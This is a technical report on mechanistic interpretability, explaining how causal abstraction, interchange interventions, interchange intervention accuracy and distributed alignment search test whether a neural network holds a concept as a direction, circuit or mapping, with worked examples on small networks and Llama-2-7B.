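# Testing whether a neural network holds a concept as a vector, a circuit or a mapping: causal abstraction and interchange interventions

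## Three accounts of how a network holds a concept

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A language model that continues "hot is to cold as big is to" with "small" behaves as if it had the concept of an antonym. Some researchers identify such a concept with a direction in the space of the network's internal states, others with a circuit, a set of connected parts that together compute something, and others with a mapping, a function from one representation to another. They test these claims with interchange interventions, in which they swap internal states between two runs of the network and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

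### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the type used in current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). It then revises these vectors in a series of layers and uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, the vector at each token position has 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A site is the combination of a layer and a token position.

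Two kinds of component do the revising. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes weights over the tokens so far, and sums vectors derived from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a non-linear function to each position separately. Neither kind overwrites anything. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that one layer turns the vector h into

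h′ = h + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The state at any layer therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier components have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, which is a common simplification. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single head contributed.

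### A direction or subspace

The best-known evidence for directions comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding one fixed vector to "king" therefore gives a vector near "queen", and it is natural to call the added vector gender. It is less clear how far such regularities extend. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), a well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

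The linear representation hypothesis generalises the idea by treating each concept as a direction φ. The projection of a state h onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes the network's behaviour accordingly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the vector of one concept. A concept that takes more than one number to describe occupies a subspace spanned by several directions.

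*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear hypothesis alongside a stricter and a more permissive alternative. Under the stricter one, the neuron-aligned hypothesis (called the privileged bases hypothesis in the paper), concepts line up with individual neurons, the separate coordinates of the activation vector. Researchers have found single neurons with a clear meaning, but also many that respond to several unrelated concepts. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect concepts to align with them there. The linear hypothesis allows any direction or flat subspace, with the neuron as a special case. The non-linear hypothesis also allows curved arrangements. Networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no guarantee that they store information linearly.

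The strong claim that every concept is a direction has counterexamples. Transformers represent the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks (an older design) represent a token's position in concentric layers. The circle may be a weaker objection than it sounds, because it lies in a plane, so the concept can still be a linear subspace even though it isn't a single direction.

The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues criticize it for this, and want researchers to specify the model, site, concept and data for each claim. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Linear classifiers recovered "mine" and "yours" stones from its activations with 99% accuracy. Earlier linear classifiers for "black" and "white" stones had reached only 62–75%, which looked like evidence against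 linearity.

### A circuit

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or meaningful directions in their activations, and the edges are the flows of information between them. The textbook example is a pair of attention heads, known as induction heads, that continues repeated patterns. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position. The later head uses that information to find where the current token occurred before, and makes the network more likely to predict the token that followed it. On the circuit account, this procedure is how the network holds the concept of repetition, and we need not look for anything else that represents it.

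Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a smaller example by hand for the concept "same". Given two numbers x₁ and x₂, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the numbers are equal. Both units are needed to detect equality, because the first is also zero whenever x₁ is smaller than x₂. A second pair of units compares x₃ and x₄ in the same way, and later units check whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

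### A mapping

Some concepts look more like relations than properties. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) describes relational concepts as "mappings between entities". On this account, the concept of an antonym is the mapping that takes "hot" to "cold" and "big" to "small". Research on analogy has a related notion, structural alignment. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) defines it as a one-to-one correspondence between the elements of two situations that makes their relations as similar as possible.

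For a concrete mapping, take countries and capitals. Lee and colleagues discuss experiments that model a relation as

(state for the object) = W · (state for the subject) + b,

with one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation, whether the subject is France or Japan. The formula works well for country and capital and poorly for company and chief executive, even though the models know both kinds of fact. It tends to work for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text. If W leaves its input unchanged, all that remains is the addition of b, which is the king–queen case. A direction shifts every subject by the same amount, whereas a mapping may shift each subject differently.

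### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The vector and circuit accounts don't conflict when one circuit writes a vector that another reads. In the hand-built network, the next layer receives the first pair of units only through their sum. The answer to "are x₁ and x₂ the same?" therefore lies along a direction, which one circuit writes to and another reads from.

A vector produced by part of a circuit can also trigger a mapping. A function vector, for example, is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads while a model works through examples of a task. When the antonym function vector is added to the model's state on the bare prompt "fast:", the model answers "slow". *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in transformers that learn analogies, where attention retrieves the source entity and the network adds to it a vector that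 represents the mapping.

The accounts conflict when they identify different things as "the concept". Opiełka and colleagues ranked the attention heads of four language models in two ways. One ranking used causal effect, measured by how much a head's output helps restore the right answer when inserted into a scrambled prompt. The other used consistency, measured by how similar a head's outputs are across prompts that illustrate the same concept, whether in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any model, and the top twenty shared at most four. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Looking for a single stable vector for "antonym" will therefore lead to different places in the network than looking for the parts that produce the answer. Adding the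 stable vectors to the residual stream also shifts the model's answers, but the shift is smaller when the prompt formats match.

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found no linear representation of "previous" or "next" that stayed stable when the format changed. They connect this with the models' poor generalisation on such tasks, which suggests that the models lack the abstract concept. Someone who thinks networks hold concepts as circuits could reply that a network may compute "next" each time without storing it. Barez and colleagues mention a general version of that view, in which the supposed representations are by-products of circuits at work.

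### Decoding is not use

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network represents a person's birth year. The easiest check is a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict the year from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation. They distinguish it from the representation's use, the step from activations to output, which a probe does not test.

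Several older results support the same point. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. They found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that Ravichander and colleagues, also in 2021, showed that probes can score highly on properties the model does not need.

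In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. They used ordinary least squares to find the direction that best decodes the birth year, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the years have a variance of 1.

They then tested whether the network used the probe's direction. They ran the network on a base prompt, but replaced its activation's value along that direction with the value from a source prompt and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the network used the direction, a value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s should move its prediction for someone born in the 1920s towards the 1980s. On average, the swap brought predictions no closer, and the mean squared error against the source's decade was 13.7 (an error of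 about 3.7 decades), the same as with no intervention. They also fitted a direction to the outcomes of swaps, using a method called distributed alignment search. This direction decoded the decade far less accurately than the probe's, with an error of 0.69, but swapping along it reduced the error against the source's decade to 6.4.

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Along each principal direction of the activations, least squares sets the probe's weight to

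(covariance with the year) ÷ (variance of the activations).

Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a very large weight. Ridge regression adds a constant to the divisor, which reduces this effect. With the best ridge probe, the error after swapping fell to 7.1, close to that of the fitted direction. Decoding can therefore find a usable direction, but Emneby and colleagues needed the swaps to identify which probe had found it.

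The Llama probes were scored on the same prompts used to fit them, with only about two prompts per dimension, so overfitting must have inflated the least-squares probe's score. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the best-decoding probe failed in the same way on a toy transformer for which every sequence of up to eight tokens had been enumerated.

The general procedure is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Researchers run the network on the source input and record the activations at a site. They then run it on the base input, replace all or part of the activations at that site with the recorded values, and let the later layers compute as usual. The inserted values come from a real run of the network, but their combination with the rest of the base's activations may be new.

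A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that works. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave a model prompts whose examples illustrated one of eight tasks. They could decode the task with 100% accuracy at a position where replacing the activations never made the model switch tasks. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens made it switch in 96% of trials for the most favourable pair of tasks, but the mean over 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Most pairs had only ten test inputs. Still, a network can hold the same information at several positions, and a swap at one of them will then fail to reveal it.

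### Two recurring tasks

Researchers need a definite hypothesis about what the network computes to predict what a swap should do. This hypothesis is a high-level causal model, or algorithm, made up of a small set of variables and rules. Much of the research compares networks with such models on two tasks, both of which Sutter and colleagues use.

Hierarchical equality asks whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. In the version used by Sutter and colleagues, each of the four items is a list of four numbers, and a small three-layer network solves the task almost perfectly. One candidate algorithm stores whether w = x, then compares that result with the result for the other pair. Another stores w itself. Swapping the stored value in a base input for the one from a source input can distinguish the two algorithms. For example, the base could be (a, a, b, b),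 for which the answer is true, and the source could have c for both w and x. If the network stores the result of the comparison, the swap replaces "equal" with "equal" and the answer stays true. If it stores w, the swap replaces the first a with c, so the left pair no longer matches and the answer becomes false.

In indirect object identification, a network continues ordinary text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues test an algorithm with a single inner variable, the order of the names. The order here is ABBA (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and then Juana as the answer), and the alternative is ABAB. The algorithm outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Suppose the source sentence is one in which Omar and Lena find a map and Omar gives it to Lena, which has the order ABAB. If the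 network holds the order as a separate variable, then moving only that variable from the source into the Juana sentence should produce "Kristi", which is the correct answer to neither sentence.

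## When a causal model counts as a description of a network

To test an algorithm with such swaps, a researcher must know which part of the network corresponds to which variable of the algorithm, and what must be true for the two to match. The theory of causal abstraction addresses both problems. It began as an account of how a detailed and a coarse causal model of the same system, such as a gas, an electorate or a brain, can agree. Researchers later applied it to neural networks.

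### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable (its mechanism) that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order until every variable has a value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses logical conjunction as a minimal example. The inputs P and Q are each true or false. The variable V₁ copies P, V₂ copies Q, and the output V₃ is true only if V₁ and V₂ are both true.

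A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weighted sums and non-linear functions as mechanisms. The network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues compare with this algorithm encodes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as "true" if it is positive.

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer holds the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers correctly on all four inputs:

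| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The table doesn't show whether the network works as the algorithm does, with a separate variable for each input. To test this, we need interventions. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we run the algorithm on (false, true) but fix V₁ to true, the output changes from false to true. Likewise, if we run the network on (0, 1) but fix h₁ to 1.34, the output rises to 0.48, which also counts as true.

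An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable to its value on the source input, so it can insert only values that some input produces. This restriction hardly matters for V₁, which has only two values, both of which occur, but it matters a great deal for h₁. No input to this network produces h₁ = 1.34, so an interchange intervention would never insert that value.

### The consistency condition

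The general definition of agreement between two causal models comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They called it an exact transformation. Their version compares probability distributions, because they allowed for random noise. Neural networks are usually deterministic once the input is fixed, so Geiger, Harding and Icard can state the condition more simply:

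τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and i is an intervention on the network. L_i is the network with that intervention in place. Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The state map τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and the intervention map ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

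On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If H is an exact transformation of L, both sides give the same state for every intervention that ω covers.

Rubenstein and colleagues place two further requirements on ω. Every intervention on the algorithm must correspond to at least one on the network, since otherwise the algorithm would describe manipulations that nobody could carry out. ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for the interventions ω maps them to.

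A high-level causal model can fail when one of its variables combines causes that have different effects. For example, doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which medical consensus holds to be harmful, and HDL, which it holds to be protective. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total and opposite effects on the heart. At the high level the two diets are the same intervention, so no high-level rule can predict both results. The same problem can arise when a researcher groups neurons that have different effects on the output.

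### Matching variables to groups of neurons

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations are too easy to find. Their first objection is that a convenient choice of probability distribution can hide real differences between two models. They therefore required a match for every distribution over the low-level model's background conditions. This objection has little force for a deterministic network. Their second objection, which does apply to networks, is that choosing ω independently of τ can mask differences between what interventions do at the two levels, so they required τ to determine ω.

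They use an election to show why the allowed interventions matter. A detailed model has a variable for each of 99 voters, in three groups of 33. A coarse model records only the number of "yes" votes in each group and which side wins. If campaigners can intervene only by running advertisements, the two models can agree. But if someone could make voter 3 vote "yes", the other 32 members of the group might still vote either way. The group's total could then be anything from 1 to 33, so no setting of the coarse variable corresponds to this intervention. Fixing all 33 votes does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total.

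A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if τ maps the states that the low-level intervention leaves possible to exactly the states that the high-level one leaves possible. Beckers and Halpern call the relation between the two models a strong abstraction if every high-level intervention has such a low-level counterpart.

Constructive abstraction is the special case that Beckers and Halpern expected to be most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and a function translates each group's values into values of its high-level variable. Some low-level variables may correspond to no high-level variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this definition to neural networks, where researchers test whether it holds by checking that interchange interventions on matched variables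 have the same effect at both levels.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such matching amounts to three operations. For example, in the hand-built network for "same", we first drop the later units that have no counterpart in the algorithm, then merge the two units that compare x₁ with x₂ into one variable, and finally collapse that variable's many numerical values into "same" and "different".

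The result isn't guaranteed to be an abstraction, because the last step can discard too much information. Suppose X is 0 or 1 and Y always equals X + 2. If the high-level model merges both values of X into one but keeps the values of Y separate, the value of X no longer determines Y.

To test a matching, a researcher only has to specify which neurons go with which variable, and how to read the inputs and outputs. Running both models on the same inputs then shows how to translate each activation into a value of its variable. In the conjunction example, suppose V₁ goes with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. On the input (1, 0), h₁ is 0.94 and V₁ is true, so 0.94 translates to "true". The method fails if the same activation needs two different translations. That doesn't happen with h₁, which is 0 or −0.34 when P is false and 0.60 or 0.94 when P is true. A probe with a threshold at 0.3 would decode P from h₁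 without error.

Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap V₁ in the algorithm and h₁ in the network. In the algorithm, V₁ changes from false to true while V₂ stays true, so the output should become true. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The output is

0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26,

which counts as false. One counterexample is enough to show that the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network under this matching, even though the network never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs.

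The swap fails because the network spreads P over both neurons. When x₁ goes from 0 to 1, h₁ rises by 0.94 and h₂ rises by 0.34. Swapping only h₁ leaves out the rise in h₂, which would have been just enough to make the output positive.

### Re-describing the activations first

Geiger, Wu and colleagues fix the problem by undoing the rotation. They describe the hidden layer with new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

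y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing y₁ in the base with its value from the source gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The network's output is then 0.08, which counts as true and matches the algorithm's output. The same holds for every other base and source, so the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we match V₁ with y₁ and V₂ with y₂. The earlier failure came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

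In terms of the original neurons, this swap adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, so it moves the hidden state only along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The network therefore holds V₁ as a direction, in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, although swapping either neuron alone does not have the same effect as changing V₁.

A re-description of this kind is called a translation. It is an invertible function from the old variables to new ones, so it loses no information, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. An algorithm H is an abstraction under translation of a network L if we can translate L into new coordinates such that H is a constructive abstraction of the result. The function that translates L is called the alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose abstraction under translation as the definition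 of a system implementing an algorithm.

For a general alignment map R, the swap replaces the base's activations h with

h_new = R⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from R(source), the remaining coordinates from R(base)).

The rotated swap changes both h₁ and h₂, but each still depends partly on the base input. Because neither becomes a constant, the swap is no longer a hard intervention on the neurons. Earlier versions of the theory allowed only interventions that replace a mechanism outright. Such interventions can't isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with another, as quantities in trained networks usually do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extended the theory to "interventionals", operations that take the old mechanisms and return new ones.

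Almost any change to a model is an interventional, but only some sets of interventionals behave like hard interventions. In these sets, the order of operations on different variables must not matter, and the later of two operations on the same variable must override the earlier one. Setting the tens digit of a number to 7 passes both tests. The result depends on the old number, because the other digits stay the same, but the operation acts exactly like a hard intervention on a variable called "tens digit". Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails, because a second flip restores the original value instead of having the same effect as a single flip. Swaps in rotated coordinates pass, so a researcher may treat y₁ as a variable in its own right.

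### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact agreement is rare in networks trained on realistic tasks, so researchers usually report how often the two models agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) ÷ (all swaps tested).

The comparison uses only the final outputs, translated into the algorithm's terms. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

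Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues derive IIA from a more general measure of approximate agreement. A researcher using this measure must choose a distance between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the distances. For IIA, the distance depends only on whether the outputs match, and the statistic is the average. The earlier *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest distance over all interventions, so the worst case alone determines the score.

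The choice of average or worst case makes a big difference even in the two-neuron network. Four bases and four sources give 16 pairs. If we use the wrong matching, V₁ with h₁, the network gives the predicted answer on 15 of them, all except the pair above with (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source. The matching therefore has an IIA of 94% but fails completely by the worst-case standard.

The score also depends on which pairs are tested. On 12 of the 16 pairs, the algorithm predicts that swapping V₁ won't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would score 75%. If we test only the four pairs on which the answer should change, the failed matching scores 75% and the swap that does nothing scores zero. The rotated matching scores 100% on either set. An IIA figure means little unless we know how the researchers chose the pairs and what an uninformative swap would have scored on them.

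A score just below 100% can also be hard to interpret. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm except on one pair of different items, which it treats as the same. We could say that the network implements the algorithm and misrepresents that one pair. But a second algorithm, with the exception written into its rules, would fit the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because it is more useful for prediction. That seems reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the score alone which algorithm to attribute to the network.

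### Which re-descriptions, and which interventions

The definition of abstraction under translation depends on which alignment maps the researcher permits. These might be only rotations, all invertible linear maps, or any invertible function. Most work on language models uses linear maps, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues use distributed alignment search to learn a rotation from data.

A small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows what a more permissive choice would allow. The circuit solves the equality task for four inputs, a₁ to a₄. One of its inner variables, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. The other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this from D₁ and D₂ together, since the second pair matches exactly when they have the same value. Replacing D₂ with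 a new variable, "D₁ and D₂ are the same", is an invertible translation that turns the circuit into the familiar algorithm with a separate variable for each pair.

Fixing the result for the first pair is one simple step in the translated model, but in the original circuit it means fixing D₁ and also rewriting the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on a₃ and a₄. Many people would deny that the original circuit really computes the second comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it implements the algorithm, because the translated model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention it describes. They see the problem as one of explanation, since a contrived translation may be of little help in predicting how the system will behave on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no restriction on the maps, nearly any algorithm fits nearly any network that solves the task.

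The researcher must also decide which interventions to check. Running both models gives translation rules only for activations that some input produces, so the test doesn't cover fixing h₁ to 1.34, which has no translation. This keeps the test close to what the network actually does, but an algorithm that passes may poorly predict the effects of activations that no input produces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted value comes from a run that already contains a swap, and these can produce combinations of activations that no single input would.

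Even the number of permitted interventions grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand for the equality task with three possible shapes in four positions, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping the result for one pair of shapes requires a base input and a source input, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations to check. Swapping the results for both pairs, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. They could verify by computer that the algorithm fits this network exactly. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so any IIA is an estimate from a sample.

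### Recent versions of the theory

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to unify these definitions using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) starts from queries, the questions a model can answer, such as what the output will be for a given input if we fix V₁. An abstraction pairs queries about the algorithm with queries about the network, and requires translation and computation to give the same result in either order. Exact transformations, constructive abstraction and swaps in rotated coordinates all fit this pattern.

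Definitions of causal abstraction usually map particular interventions on the network up to the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull argue that many of these definitions are easier to understand in the opposite direction, starting from the algorithm's variables and asking what it means to intervene on each one in the network. They also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each rule of the algorithm to match a definite arrangement of the network's components. Saying that this relation holds is closer to a claim about circuits than saying only that the effects of interventions agree. They leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it. In their view, a corrected version of the definition in Englberger and Dhami's *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) amounts to this stricter relation.

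All of these definitions require an algorithm that somebody has already proposed, which is a serious limitation for a network that predicts how proteins fold, where nobody knows what the algorithm might be. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements instead. They assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that a causal model over those factors is then an abstraction of the detailed one. To recover the factors from data, they also assume that each factor has some low-level variables that influence only that factor and some that are influenced only by it.

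## Finding the subspace that carries a variable: distributed alignment search

We could find the right coordinates for the two-neuron network because its designers built it around a 20-degree rotation. For a trained network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, and there are infinitely many possibilities. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent. It starts with a random subspace and adjusts it in small steps, so that swapping the values in this subspace between two runs has an effect closer to the one the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in the same paper as the two-neuron example.

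### The procedure

1. State a high-level causal model and choose the variable to look for.
2. Choose a site, where the network's activation is a vector h of d numbers, and a subspace size k.
3. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the causal model on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the output y*.
4. Start with a random matrix Q that has d rows and k columns. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others.
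5. Run the network on both inputs. At the site, replace the base's activation h_b with h_b + QQᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source's activation, and let the later layers compute as usual.
6. Adjust Q to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y*), where p(y*) is the probability that the network now gives to the predicted output. The network's own weights stay fixed. Repeat steps 5 and 6 over many pairs.
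7. Compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The formula in step 5 is easiest to read from right to left. Multiplying the difference between the source and base activations, h_s − h_b, by Qᵀ gives k numbers, which are its components along the k columns of Q. Multiplying these by Q turns them back into a vector of d numbers. Adding that vector to h_b gives an activation with the source's values inside the subspace and the base's values outside it.

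In the two-neuron network, d is 2, k is 1 and the correct Q is the column (0.94, 0.34). With this Q, step 5 does the same thing as replacing the rotated coordinate y₁.

IIA itself is no use for training because it changes in jumps. Suppose Q starts at (1, 0), so that only h₁ is swapped. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, this is the earlier failed swap, where the output is −0.26 but should be positive. Tilting Q by 10 degrees raises the output to −0.06. The answer is still false and IIA is unchanged, but the correct answer, true, has become more probable. This lowers the loss, so gradient descent can make progress. In this network, every angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100% over all 16 pairs, so a perfect score doesn't identify the true angle of 20 degrees.

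The columns must be orthonormal for the swap to replace the old value with the new one. If they were longer than unit length, the formula would exaggerate the difference and could insert a value far beyond anything in either run. Geiger and colleagues learned a full d × d rotation and swapped its first k coordinates, but noted that the k columns alone would be enough. Most later work, including *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains only those columns. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional vector, this means learning 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

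### How a bad choice shows

The choice of training pairs matters most, and researchers favour pairs on which the answer should change, so that a subspace that does nothing scores badly. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) looks for a subspace that marks an expression as metaphorical. Its training alternates between moving activations from literal prompts into metaphorical ones and the reverse, so a subspace that pushed every output towards "literal" would fail on half of the steps.

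*Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process certain sentence structures, adds a control by training a second subspace for every original one, using the same pairs with the labels flipped. If flipped labels were as easy to fit as the real ones, a good fit to the real ones would be poor evidence for the hypothesis.

At a wrong site, the IIA stays near what a random subspace would score, so researchers usually try every site. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fits a one-dimensional subspace at every layer and at every position in its sentence templates. Comparing results across sites can also be informative. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests whether the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct infers what a drug does from an affix in its name. A single direction per layer was enough to change the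 model's choice, and the effects were strongest around layers 7 to 10.

If k is too small, the subspace holds only part of the variable, and widening it raises the IIA. A k that is too large is harder to notice because the subspace can also carry other variables and still give a high IIA. At k = d, the swap replaces the entire activation and Q no longer matters. A result that barely depends on k is reassuring. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found stable results for 64, 128 and 256 dimensions in a small language model that adds three numbers.

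Training can also get stuck at a poor Q, so researchers usually start several times from different random matrices. Many papers report only the best run, which is defensible if the aim is to find out whether a good subspace exists. But choosing the best run inflates the score a little, which is one reason to test on fresh pairs.

Sometimes the search doesn't find a subspace that works. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The problems in each pair differ in the carry that enters the tens or hundreds column, and swapping it should change exactly one digit of the answer. The best site was at layer 7, just before the model computes that column. The learned subspaces took up just over half of the activation's dimensions, yet swapping them on held-out pairs produced the predicted answer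 only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The scores were about as low on the pairs used to choose between training runs (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. Either the model doesn't hold the carry at that site in a form that a linear swap can move, or the search missed it.

### The original experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether (w = x) = (y = z). They trained a three-layer network until it answered perfectly, even on random vectors not seen in training, and compared it with three causal models. One stores both comparisons, w = x and y = z. Another stores only whether w = x. The third stores the identity of w and makes all the comparisons in the last step. All three solve the task, so the network's answers can't distinguish them without interventions.

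The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using the largest subspace tested. Chance is about 50%. The baseline is a search without rotation, which tries groups of neighbouring neurons in turn and keeps the best.

| Stored in the causal model | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| | Groups of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
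| Whether w = x | DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| | Groups of neurons | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Identity of w | DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| | Groups of neurons | 50% | 51% | 54% |

At layer 1 the network behaves as if it stored the two comparisons. A researcher looking only at groups of neurons would have missed this, because even the neuron-aligned arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached only 73%. The drop after layer 1 may occur because the network has begun to combine the two comparisons into the answer, so no separate part carries either of them.

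The DAS scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Reusing the training pairs matters less here than it would for a language model, because a 16 × 16 rotation can overfit 640,000 random pairs only slightly. A group of neurons is a special case of a subspace, so a perfect search over subspaces would score at least as high as a search over groups of the same number of neurons. Yet for w = x at layers 2 and 3, the neuron search scores higher. Either DAS stopped at a poor rotation there, or the neuron search gained a few points by picking the best of many noisy scores.

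The neuron search was also far from exhaustive. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds (19 years), compared with the 502 seconds DAS took.

A subspace that seems to hold "w = x" might instead hold w and x separately, leaving later layers to compare them. To check, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to find the identity of w. Its IIA was about 51%, no better than chance. The subspace therefore held whether w and x were equal but not their identities, at least in any form the second rotation could find. The same check gave a different result in their other experiment, on entailment between words.

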